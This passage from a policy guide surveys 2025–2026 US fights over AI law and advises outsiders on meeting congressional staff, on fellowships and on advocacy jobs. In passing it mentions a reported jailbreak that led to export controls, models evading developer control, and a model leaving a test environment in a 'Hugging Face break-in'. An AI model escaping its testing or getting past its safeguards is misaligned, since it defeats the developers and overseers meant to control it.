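The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

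The main objection to the wording is that it would outlaw AI that people already use. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen quotes a press release in which the sponsors themselves warn that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI," both of which are abilities on the list. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

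Schlangen is probably right about the text. The sponsors do want to stop work on the most advanced systems, but the precursor ban, unlike the pause, is permanent. Read literally, the bill would make it a crime for a company to keep a model it had already trained. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. The drafters could make the text match that promise by banning each ability only above a measured level, rather than banning any trace of it.

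In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the larger bill. But that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it, so he would still have to write the definition, which is the hardest part.

A researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group and an engineer at Google DeepMind endorsed the ban, according to the Associated Press. The Alliance for Secure AI, which had backed the kill switch bill, praised the ban's sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach." Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, offered a far milder alternative in early September. Their Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, Common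 Dreams reported.

### How the Senate killed the moratorium

While Congress argued about federal rules, Republican leaders tried to stop the states from making their own. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, so Democrats could not filibuster it, but everything in it had to concern federal money. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium so that states would lose access to some federal broadband funds if they regulated AI.

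Supporters argued that companies could not follow 50 different sets of rules. S&P Global (2025) cites a technology trade group's estimate that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion, though the group's members had an interest in the result.

Opponents of the moratorium had various reasons. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, wrote that it would strip consumers of protection without replacing it. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, defended their states' right to protect their residents. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted that she had voted for the House bill without knowing the moratorium was in it. She said nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument in *The New York Times*. Their point about how fast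 AI was developing was the closest of these objections to the risk-focused community's concerns.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children and musicians, and her state had a law against using AI to imitate an artist's voice. On June 29 she agreed with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. But the exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics feared that companies would use this phrase to attack the laws Blackburn wanted to protect. She abandoned the deal the next day and proposed removing the moratorium.

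Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he knew he had lost. A few days earlier, the moratorium had looked likely to pass.

The defeat mattered for existential risk because states were writing laws that Congress would not write. That September, California enacted a law requiring the largest developers to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, which it defines to include a model evading its developer's control. New York enacted Alex Bores's RAISE Act in December. The moratorium would probably have made both laws unenforceable.

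### Preemption since then

In November 2025, Trump asked Congress to try again to block state AI laws, either in a separate bill or in the annual defense act, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress again drops bid to block state AI laws*. On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense act "wasn't the best place" for the measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes both failures to the same mistake by Scalise and Cruz, who wanted to remove state rules without offering a meaningful federal standard in return.

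Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most "onerous" ones, since a president cannot cancel a state law. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms.

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress its own AI plan and asked for a law by the end of the year. The plan would override state laws that hold AI developers liable and would create no new regulator. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) warned that the plan could fail for lack of consensus. Blackburn released a rival 291-page draft, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*.

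The draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June offered a three-year preemption in exchange for audits and safety plans, a trade missing from earlier attempts. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI still objected that the federal rules did "not justify preempting states' ability to pass their own AI safeguards," according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026).

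By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these plans, and the White House's deadline was weeks away. The dispute may continue after Democrats take control in January. Trahan and two other Democrats helped release the June draft, so some in the party will accept preemption if the federal rules are strong enough.

### Voluntary testing and forced withdrawal

The White House began to want early access to new models after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. Trump's advisers disagreed about how much to ask of the companies. Lawfare reported that the White House had invited technology executives to a signing ceremony in May and canceled it hours before, after David Sacks and others objected by phone. Twelve days later Trump signed a version that shortened the government's access to new models from 90 days to 30.

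Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), dated June 2, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models," using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order does not authorize any mandatory license or approval, and it does not mention models escaping human control. The Congressional Research Service sees it as part of a shift from AI safety, including alignment with human values, to AI security.

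On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These controls restrict what companies may share with foreigners, but Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone until July 1. A report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, apparently prompted the decision to impose the controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized that decision as arbitrary because officials had used no formal test or agreed threshold. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of its models.

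Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and Altman said the government had requested the limited release. In July officials approved a broad launch. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argued in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps add up to a licensing system. No single step amounts to licensing, he wrote, but officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. A company that has seen what happened to Anthropic cannot treat the next request as optional. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October 2026, Conner asked which models the framework covers, who is allowed to read it, and whether it prevents companies from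 sharing models with foreign governments.

Conner accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to attach conditions to that power, such as public disclosure and court review, so that a president cannot use it to punish critics or favor friends.

The legal publication Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose licensing without a law behind it. But a court can act only if somebody sues, and OpenAI cooperated. Calling the system licensing still rests on only two cases and some guesswork about what companies fear. The description would be weaker if a company refused a request and released its model without consequences. For now, Conner's description fits the companies' behavior better than "voluntary" does. Trump's officials now have some of the control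 over new models that Malo Bourgon and Altman called for in 2023, but with no public rules.

### Who or what caused these results?

The risk-focused community wanted many of these measures, but other people and events often did more to bring them about.

| Result | Main cause in the public record | Link to the risk-focused community |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting rule, 2023 | Alarm after ChatGPT; national security | Strong: RAND helped draft the order |
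| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | Fake and unwanted intimate images | None apparent |
| Defeat of the moratorium, 2025 | States' rights, children, artists | Moderate: its groups joined a much larger opposition |
| Pentagon committee on advanced AI, 2025 | Military rivalry, especially with China | Unclear |
| Trump's June order, 2026 | Mythos's hacking abilities | Indirect at most |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models, 2026 | A reported jailbreak | None apparent |

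Mike Rounds's bill asked the Pentagon committee to write a strategy for the Pentagon to adopt AGI, according to BillTrack50. That task is about competing, so the committee's original name, which included "Artificial General Intelligence," is easy to misread as a sign of concern about existential risk. The final law's requirement for a policy on reducing risk is closer to what the community wants, but nothing public shows who asked for it.

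The June order is the hardest case. An online commentary, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, called it a "fairly major win for the safety contingent" in the administration, but also considered it a mistake. That contingent could include people worried about hacking, so the phrase does not establish that anyone in the White House feared extinction. The order may also be connected to earlier policy, since Loesel thought its plan for model reviews looked remarkably like the Biden rule that Trump had repealed. If officials reused the idea, RAND's work in 2023 made it easier to respond to Mythos in 2026. Early drafts or the officials' accounts could confirm this, but neither is public.

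The community's influence is easiest to see in bills that have not passed. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centers. Its findings quote the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause and the later statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, according to a draft published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026). But when Sanders announced the superintelligence ban that September, he also referred to the attack on Hugging Face, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted. Campaigners had proposed the remedy years earlier, and the hack gave Sanders a recent event to justify it.

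## How can an outsider approach the community?

By December 2026 Congress had not settled the text of any major AI safety bill, and many staffers still wanted to hear from people who could explain the subject. An outsider can meet with a staffer after a few hours of preparation, but a paid job in Washington usually takes six months to a year to arrange. Most fellowships starting in 2027 had already stopped taking applications by then.

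### Meeting a staffer

Staffers give priority to people who live in the member's district or state, so newcomers should start with their own representative and senators. After a November trip to Washington, the AI safety worker ethanelasky (2026) estimated in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* that this takes several hours. Most of that time is spent learning what the pending bills would do and deciding what to ask for. The constituent then emails or phones the office, mentions living in the district, and asks for the staffer who handles technology or AI.

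The visitor will probably meet that staffer rather than the member. The visitor can leave behind a memo, which ethanelasky suggests keeping between half a page and three pages. The shorter end is safer, since Orpheus wished in 2023 that he had brought a one-page summary to his meetings.

ControlAI has an online tool that generates a message and sends it to the user's senators. The tool saves time, but a personal request is more likely to lead to a meeting. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026), a guide for people who can't change jobs, Rob Wiblin of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours writes that representatives take "personal, effortful contact from constituents very seriously." Even personal messages can fail. One British reader complained to ControlAI's Leticia García Martínez that an MP's office sent back automated replies or polite ones that promised nothing. A PauseAI volunteer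 answered that an office does notice when many people write every week.

For the meeting itself, volunteers can use Torres's one-page *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, which draws on ControlAI's British experience but is not a ControlAI publication. Torres divides half an hour into two minutes for thanks and introductions, five for the experts who are worried, seven for how companies build AI, eight for solutions, and eight for questions and the request. A visitor who followed this plan to the minute would talk for 22 minutes before taking questions, although Torres also warns volunteers not to dominate the conversation. Orpheus's habit of first asking whether the staffer had questions is a better way to start.

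Some of Torres's prepared answers would also fail with a well-informed staffer. In one, the visitor says that experts disagree only about how large and how close the danger is, and that even the lowest estimate is 10 percent. But Andrew Ng gave the Senate an estimate of one in ten million. A visitor can acknowledge Ng's estimate and still explain why other experts are alarmed. Torres's advice to say "I don't know" when that is true is much sounder.

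Torres suggests making three requests: a briefing from the intelligence agencies or ControlAI, a prohibition on superintelligence, and a treaty to enforce the prohibition worldwide. A staffer can arrange a briefing but not a treaty, and the Center for AI Policy found that talk of a ban tended to end meetings. On a first visit, it is probably wiser to ask for the briefing or for a change to a single section of a bill. In *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, Torres also offers a four-page document to leave with the office.

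Many offices will not answer the first email. García Martínez wrote to lawmakers repeatedly, never scolding anyone for a slow reply, and found that success often depended on her email being at the top of the inbox at the right moment.

### Events and local groups

In mid-November 2026 ethanelasky attended Takeoff, a Washington event where people who work on AI safety could talk to people who help write bills. It ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Newcomers can ask the organizers whether anyone can register. AI policy happy hours in Washington and other cities are a less formal way to meet staffers and think tank employees.

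Most congressional hearings are open to the public, and a visitor can see which members ask informed questions. TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, holds information sessions for prospective applicants during its recruiting season. It also publishes a policy jobs newsletter that anyone can read. GovAI, a think tank on AI policy, opened a permanent Washington office within the past year, but the seminars and social events it advertises are for its fellows.

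People outside Washington can join a local chapter of PauseAI or ControlAI. The Torchbearer Community, a volunteer network close to ControlAI, trains citizens to meet legislators. In *Our impact*, it reports contacting hundreds of lawmakers in several countries and meeting dozens of politicians in person, so most of a new volunteer's approaches will probably not lead to a meeting.

Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026, especially wants students, parents and people in smaller cities who can give time regularly. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) lists more such groups. Most of the groups wrote their own entries and nobody has independently verified the claims, so the list is more useful for finding groups than for judging them.

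### Fellowships

Fellowships suit people who can spend several months or more in Washington. The table gives the latest published terms.

| Program | Who can apply | Term | Pay | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship | People eligible to work in the US, at three levels of experience | 6 months for junior fellows, 12 for others, from summer 2027 | Base salary of $78,000, $130,000 or at least $190,000 | Closed August 30, 2026 |
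| TechCongress, early career | US citizens and DACA recipients with 2–6 years' experience | January–October 2027 | $6,500 a month | Closed June 25, 2026; reopen summer 2027 |
| TechCongress, senior | The same, with at least 8 years' experience | January–December 2027 | $100,600 | Closed June 25, 2026; reopen summer 2027 |
| GovAI DC Winter Fellowship | People with the right to work in the US; no degree required | January 18–April 9, 2027 | $21,000 | Closed July 12, 2026 |
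| APSA Congressional Fellowship | Citizens, permanent residents, and others who arrange their own visa | 9.5 months from November | $66,000 in 2025–26 | Open in fall, close in January |
| APS Congressional Science Fellowship | US citizens with a physics-related PhD, or a master's and three years' work | September 2026–August 2027 | $88,992 | Closed November 4, 2025 |

*Prospective Fellow Resources*, from the American Political Science Association (APSA), suggests that the APSA fellowship was the only one in the table still open in early December 2026. Applicants to the American Physical Society (APS) fellowship must also be members of the society, according to the University of Illinois' *Now Open*. If Horizon and GovAI keep to the same calendar, someone who starts preparing now can apply to them and to TechCongress in summer 2027.

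Horizon divides applicants by experience. Junior fellows typically have less than three years of full-time work and no PhD. Ordinary fellows have at least three years or a PhD, and senior fellows have at least 12 years, including leadership, according to Binghamton University. Rutgers adds that all fellows must live in the Washington area during their placement. An earlier notice, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, listed citizens and green card holders as eligible, so applicants on visas may want to ask before writing the essays. Fellows hold a wide range of opinions on extinction risk, and critics object to Horizon's funding sources.

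TechCongress is stricter about experience and rejects people who have only a bachelor's degree and no full-time work, not counting internships. Applicants submit two essays, a technology policy memo, and a résumé with the name removed, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*. Those who pass this stage have interviews of 20 and 45 minutes. After three weeks of classes, fellows spend three weeks finding an office to work in, and all 95 so far have found one. Early-career fellows receive $65,000 for ten months, based on the annual rate of $78,000 given in TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. A 2026 TechCongress job notice lists the senior stipend.

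About a third of TechCongress fellows stay in government. Another third go to think tanks and civil society groups, and the rest return to industry in policy-related jobs. Horizon's alumni figure does not separate these groups, so an applicant who wants a government career should ask Horizon for a breakdown.

Fellows in GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* spend three months researching a topic of their choice with a supervisor. GovAI welcomes undergraduates and may arrange part-time terms for people who already work in Washington policy.

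Horizon runs a virtual Career Accelerator from September to May for people who are not ready for a full-time placement. The La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026) lists as suitable applicants graduate students and professors who want policy projects alongside their research, and professionals who need money and contacts for a few months between careers. Horizon also has a Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends people with government or policy experience to executive branch offices as soon as possible. Both programs had summer deadlines in 2026.

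### Jobs at advocacy groups

Advocacy groups differ in the skills they hire for. ControlAI's *Policy Advisor / Senior Policy Advisor*, for example, is a vacancy in Washington that pays $90,000 to $160,000 and involves emailing staffers, holding meetings and improving briefing materials. ControlAI wants someone credible with Republicans and counts military or national security experience as a strong advantage. It is not looking for technical experience in AI safety, which it thinks a committed person can learn quickly. It does not sponsor visas.

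Researchers may find more openings at GovAI, which announced in November 2026 that it hoped to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens over the coming years (GovAI, 2026). Technologists can also apply directly to work for a member of Congress or a state government that is implementing a new AI law. Some of these offices accept people with a technical background but no policy experience, according to ethanelasky.

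### What newcomers learn about manners

People in Washington expect visitors to keep private conversations private. At Takeoff, people involved in drafting a bill told ethanelasky about possible conditions for government-licensed AI evaluators. One would admit only for-profit companies. Another would stop evaluators from hiring people who had recently left an AI company. A third would exclude anyone funded by people with ties to AI companies, which might rule out groups with grants from Coefficient Giving.

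Conditions like these could exclude METR, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. An outsider who hears about them early has time to object. But the public can't check the story, because ethanelasky has no written draft to share and may not name the speakers. What people learn at private events is often hard to check, so a newcomer should read the next public draft closely.

A second custom is to work with both parties. GovAI advertises its fellowship as bipartisan, and ControlAI's vacancy focuses on Republicans. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) argues that advocates worry too much about partisanship, because a politician who adopts a popular policy gains support without making the policy less popular. For example, when Bernie Sanders opposed Flock surveillance cameras, many conservatives agreed with him even while insulting him. This may be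 a good argument for letting partisan broadcasters talk about AI. It is less useful to someone visiting offices, because most bills need votes from both parties in the Senate, and a staffer has little reason to listen to a visitor who seems to be campaigning for the other party.

García Martínez gives lawmakers of every party the same message, and she found that a lawmaker's party was a poor predictor of how a meeting would go. It mattered more whether the lawmaker had studied computer science, had worked on a related law, or had a child in the technology industry.

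García Martínez also learned to slow down. A British MP once offered to fetch coffee when the queue was long and their short meeting was already late. She declined, but her colleague asked for a black americano and later explained that visitors who have time only for their talking points seem to want only a signature. García Martínez now accepts the coffee, and she recommends wearing a suit. Visitors to Washington should be more careful about buying coffee for House and Senate staff, who have to follow gift rules.

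### A safety scientist becomes an advocate

Samuel Buteau had worked on AI for more than ten years and was a senior safety scientist in Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal before taking charge of ControlAI's work in Canada. He described his first year under a pseudonym in Ishual (2026), *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*. Since July 2025 he had personally briefed more than 135 members of Parliament and senators, for at least half an hour each. He had given over 200 briefings in all, and more than 40 parliamentarians publicly supported ControlAI's Canadian statement.

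Buteau's experience is good evidence that a researcher can learn to do this work. García Martínez has seen the same among colleagues with technical training, and she compares briefing lawmakers to tennis, which nobody learns from books. But one success is weak evidence of how the average researcher would do. Buteau also did this as his job, with an organization's support, so a volunteer with a few free evenings is unlikely to match his numbers.

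Advocates in Washington mostly meet staff, so a visitor has to give the staffer something easy to pass on. A researcher used to explaining difficult results to colleagues may have to practice this.

### Should newcomers move to Washington?

Many AI safety workers in the San Francisco Bay Area treat Washington as beyond their influence, but ethanelasky thinks they are wrong. Offices working on AI safety bills particularly want to talk to current and former employees of AI companies, and too few of these conversations happen. However, ethanelasky warns that visiting Washington is probably a worse use of time for people who find it hard to talk to anyone outside the technology industry.

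Gates puts more weight on local organizing. Gates thinks grassroots advocacy may be the most underfunded part of AI safety, given its urgency and how little time remains to slow AI down. Wiblin argues that most people already want companies to develop AI more carefully but don't yet treat it as a top issue. His first suggestion is therefore to talk to friends, relatives and colleagues, and only his third is to contact a representative.

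Some people in the community would rather leave advocacy to professionals. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* warns that advocates who speak outside their own field may say things any specialist would recognize as wrong, and that some warnings could encourage governments to race for the technology. Its author has since moved away from parts of this argument. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, rejects the related fear that the public is a "wild and crazy god" whom nobody should awaken.

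The warning about mistakes is a good reason for an alignment researcher not to speak off the cuff about chip exports, but it gives a constituent little reason to stay silent. A constituent can tell a staffer that AI worries them, and ask what their member of Congress is doing about it, without making a technical claim that could be wrong.

Moving to the District of Columbia also has a small drawback. The District has no senators and only a nonvoting delegate in the House, so newcomers are no longer constituents of anyone who can vote on a bill in Congress. State legislatures, meanwhile, have passed laws on advanced AI that Congress has not. For most people it makes sense to start with a meeting near home and move only for a job or fellowship.

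### One week in the city

Suppose a researcher at a Houston nonprofit lab studies how AI models behave during safety tests. She has a free week in Washington in March 2027, and by then Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have reintroduced their kill switch bill unchanged. She wants to add a sentence to the bill so that its exception for structured testing could not cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

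Three weeks before the trip, she emails five offices: her representative, her two senators, and the bill's two sponsors. She begins the emails to her representative and senators by saying that she lives in Houston, and the emails to the sponsors by describing her research. She keeps each email to five or six lines, names the section of the bill, and asks for 20 minutes with the staffer who handles AI. A week later she writes again to the offices that have not replied, and then phones them.

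Even in the spring of 2023, when Congress was curious about AI, Orpheus averaged only about six to eight meetings a week, and he had emailed staffers all over Congress. For an outsider who sends five requests, three meetings would be a good result.

She prepares one page with the problem, the July 2026 example, her proposed sentence and her phone number. Because she is asking for a change to a bill, the visit would count as lobbying if she made it for her employer, so she tells her laboratory about the trip, takes the week as vacation, and says in each meeting that she speaks only for herself.

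On Monday she goes to a hearing to see which members are interested in AI. On Tuesday she meets a legislative assistant in her representative's office. She asks what the office has been hearing about AI and learns that most calls are about data centers. She then takes two minutes to explain how a model can leave a test environment, hands over the page, and asks whether the member would support the extra sentence. The assistant wants to know how a company could report such an incident without revealing trade secrets. She says she doesn't know and promises an answer by Friday.

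One senator's office cancels on Wednesday morning, so she offers a phone call the following week. That afternoon, a staffer for one of the sponsors tells her that another group has raised the same problem and asks her to email the sentence. At a happy hour that evening, she talks about the testing exception but does not repeat what the staffer told her. A think tank researcher she meets there knows how other industries report accidents confidentially, which helps with Tuesday's question.

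On Friday she thanks everyone she met, sends the sponsor's office her sentence, and briefly answers the legislative assistant's question about trade secrets. She asks each of them whether a colleague on a relevant committee would want to see the page. In April she writes again, but only because she has a new test result to report. She also visits her representative's Houston office, where she can keep in touch without flying again.
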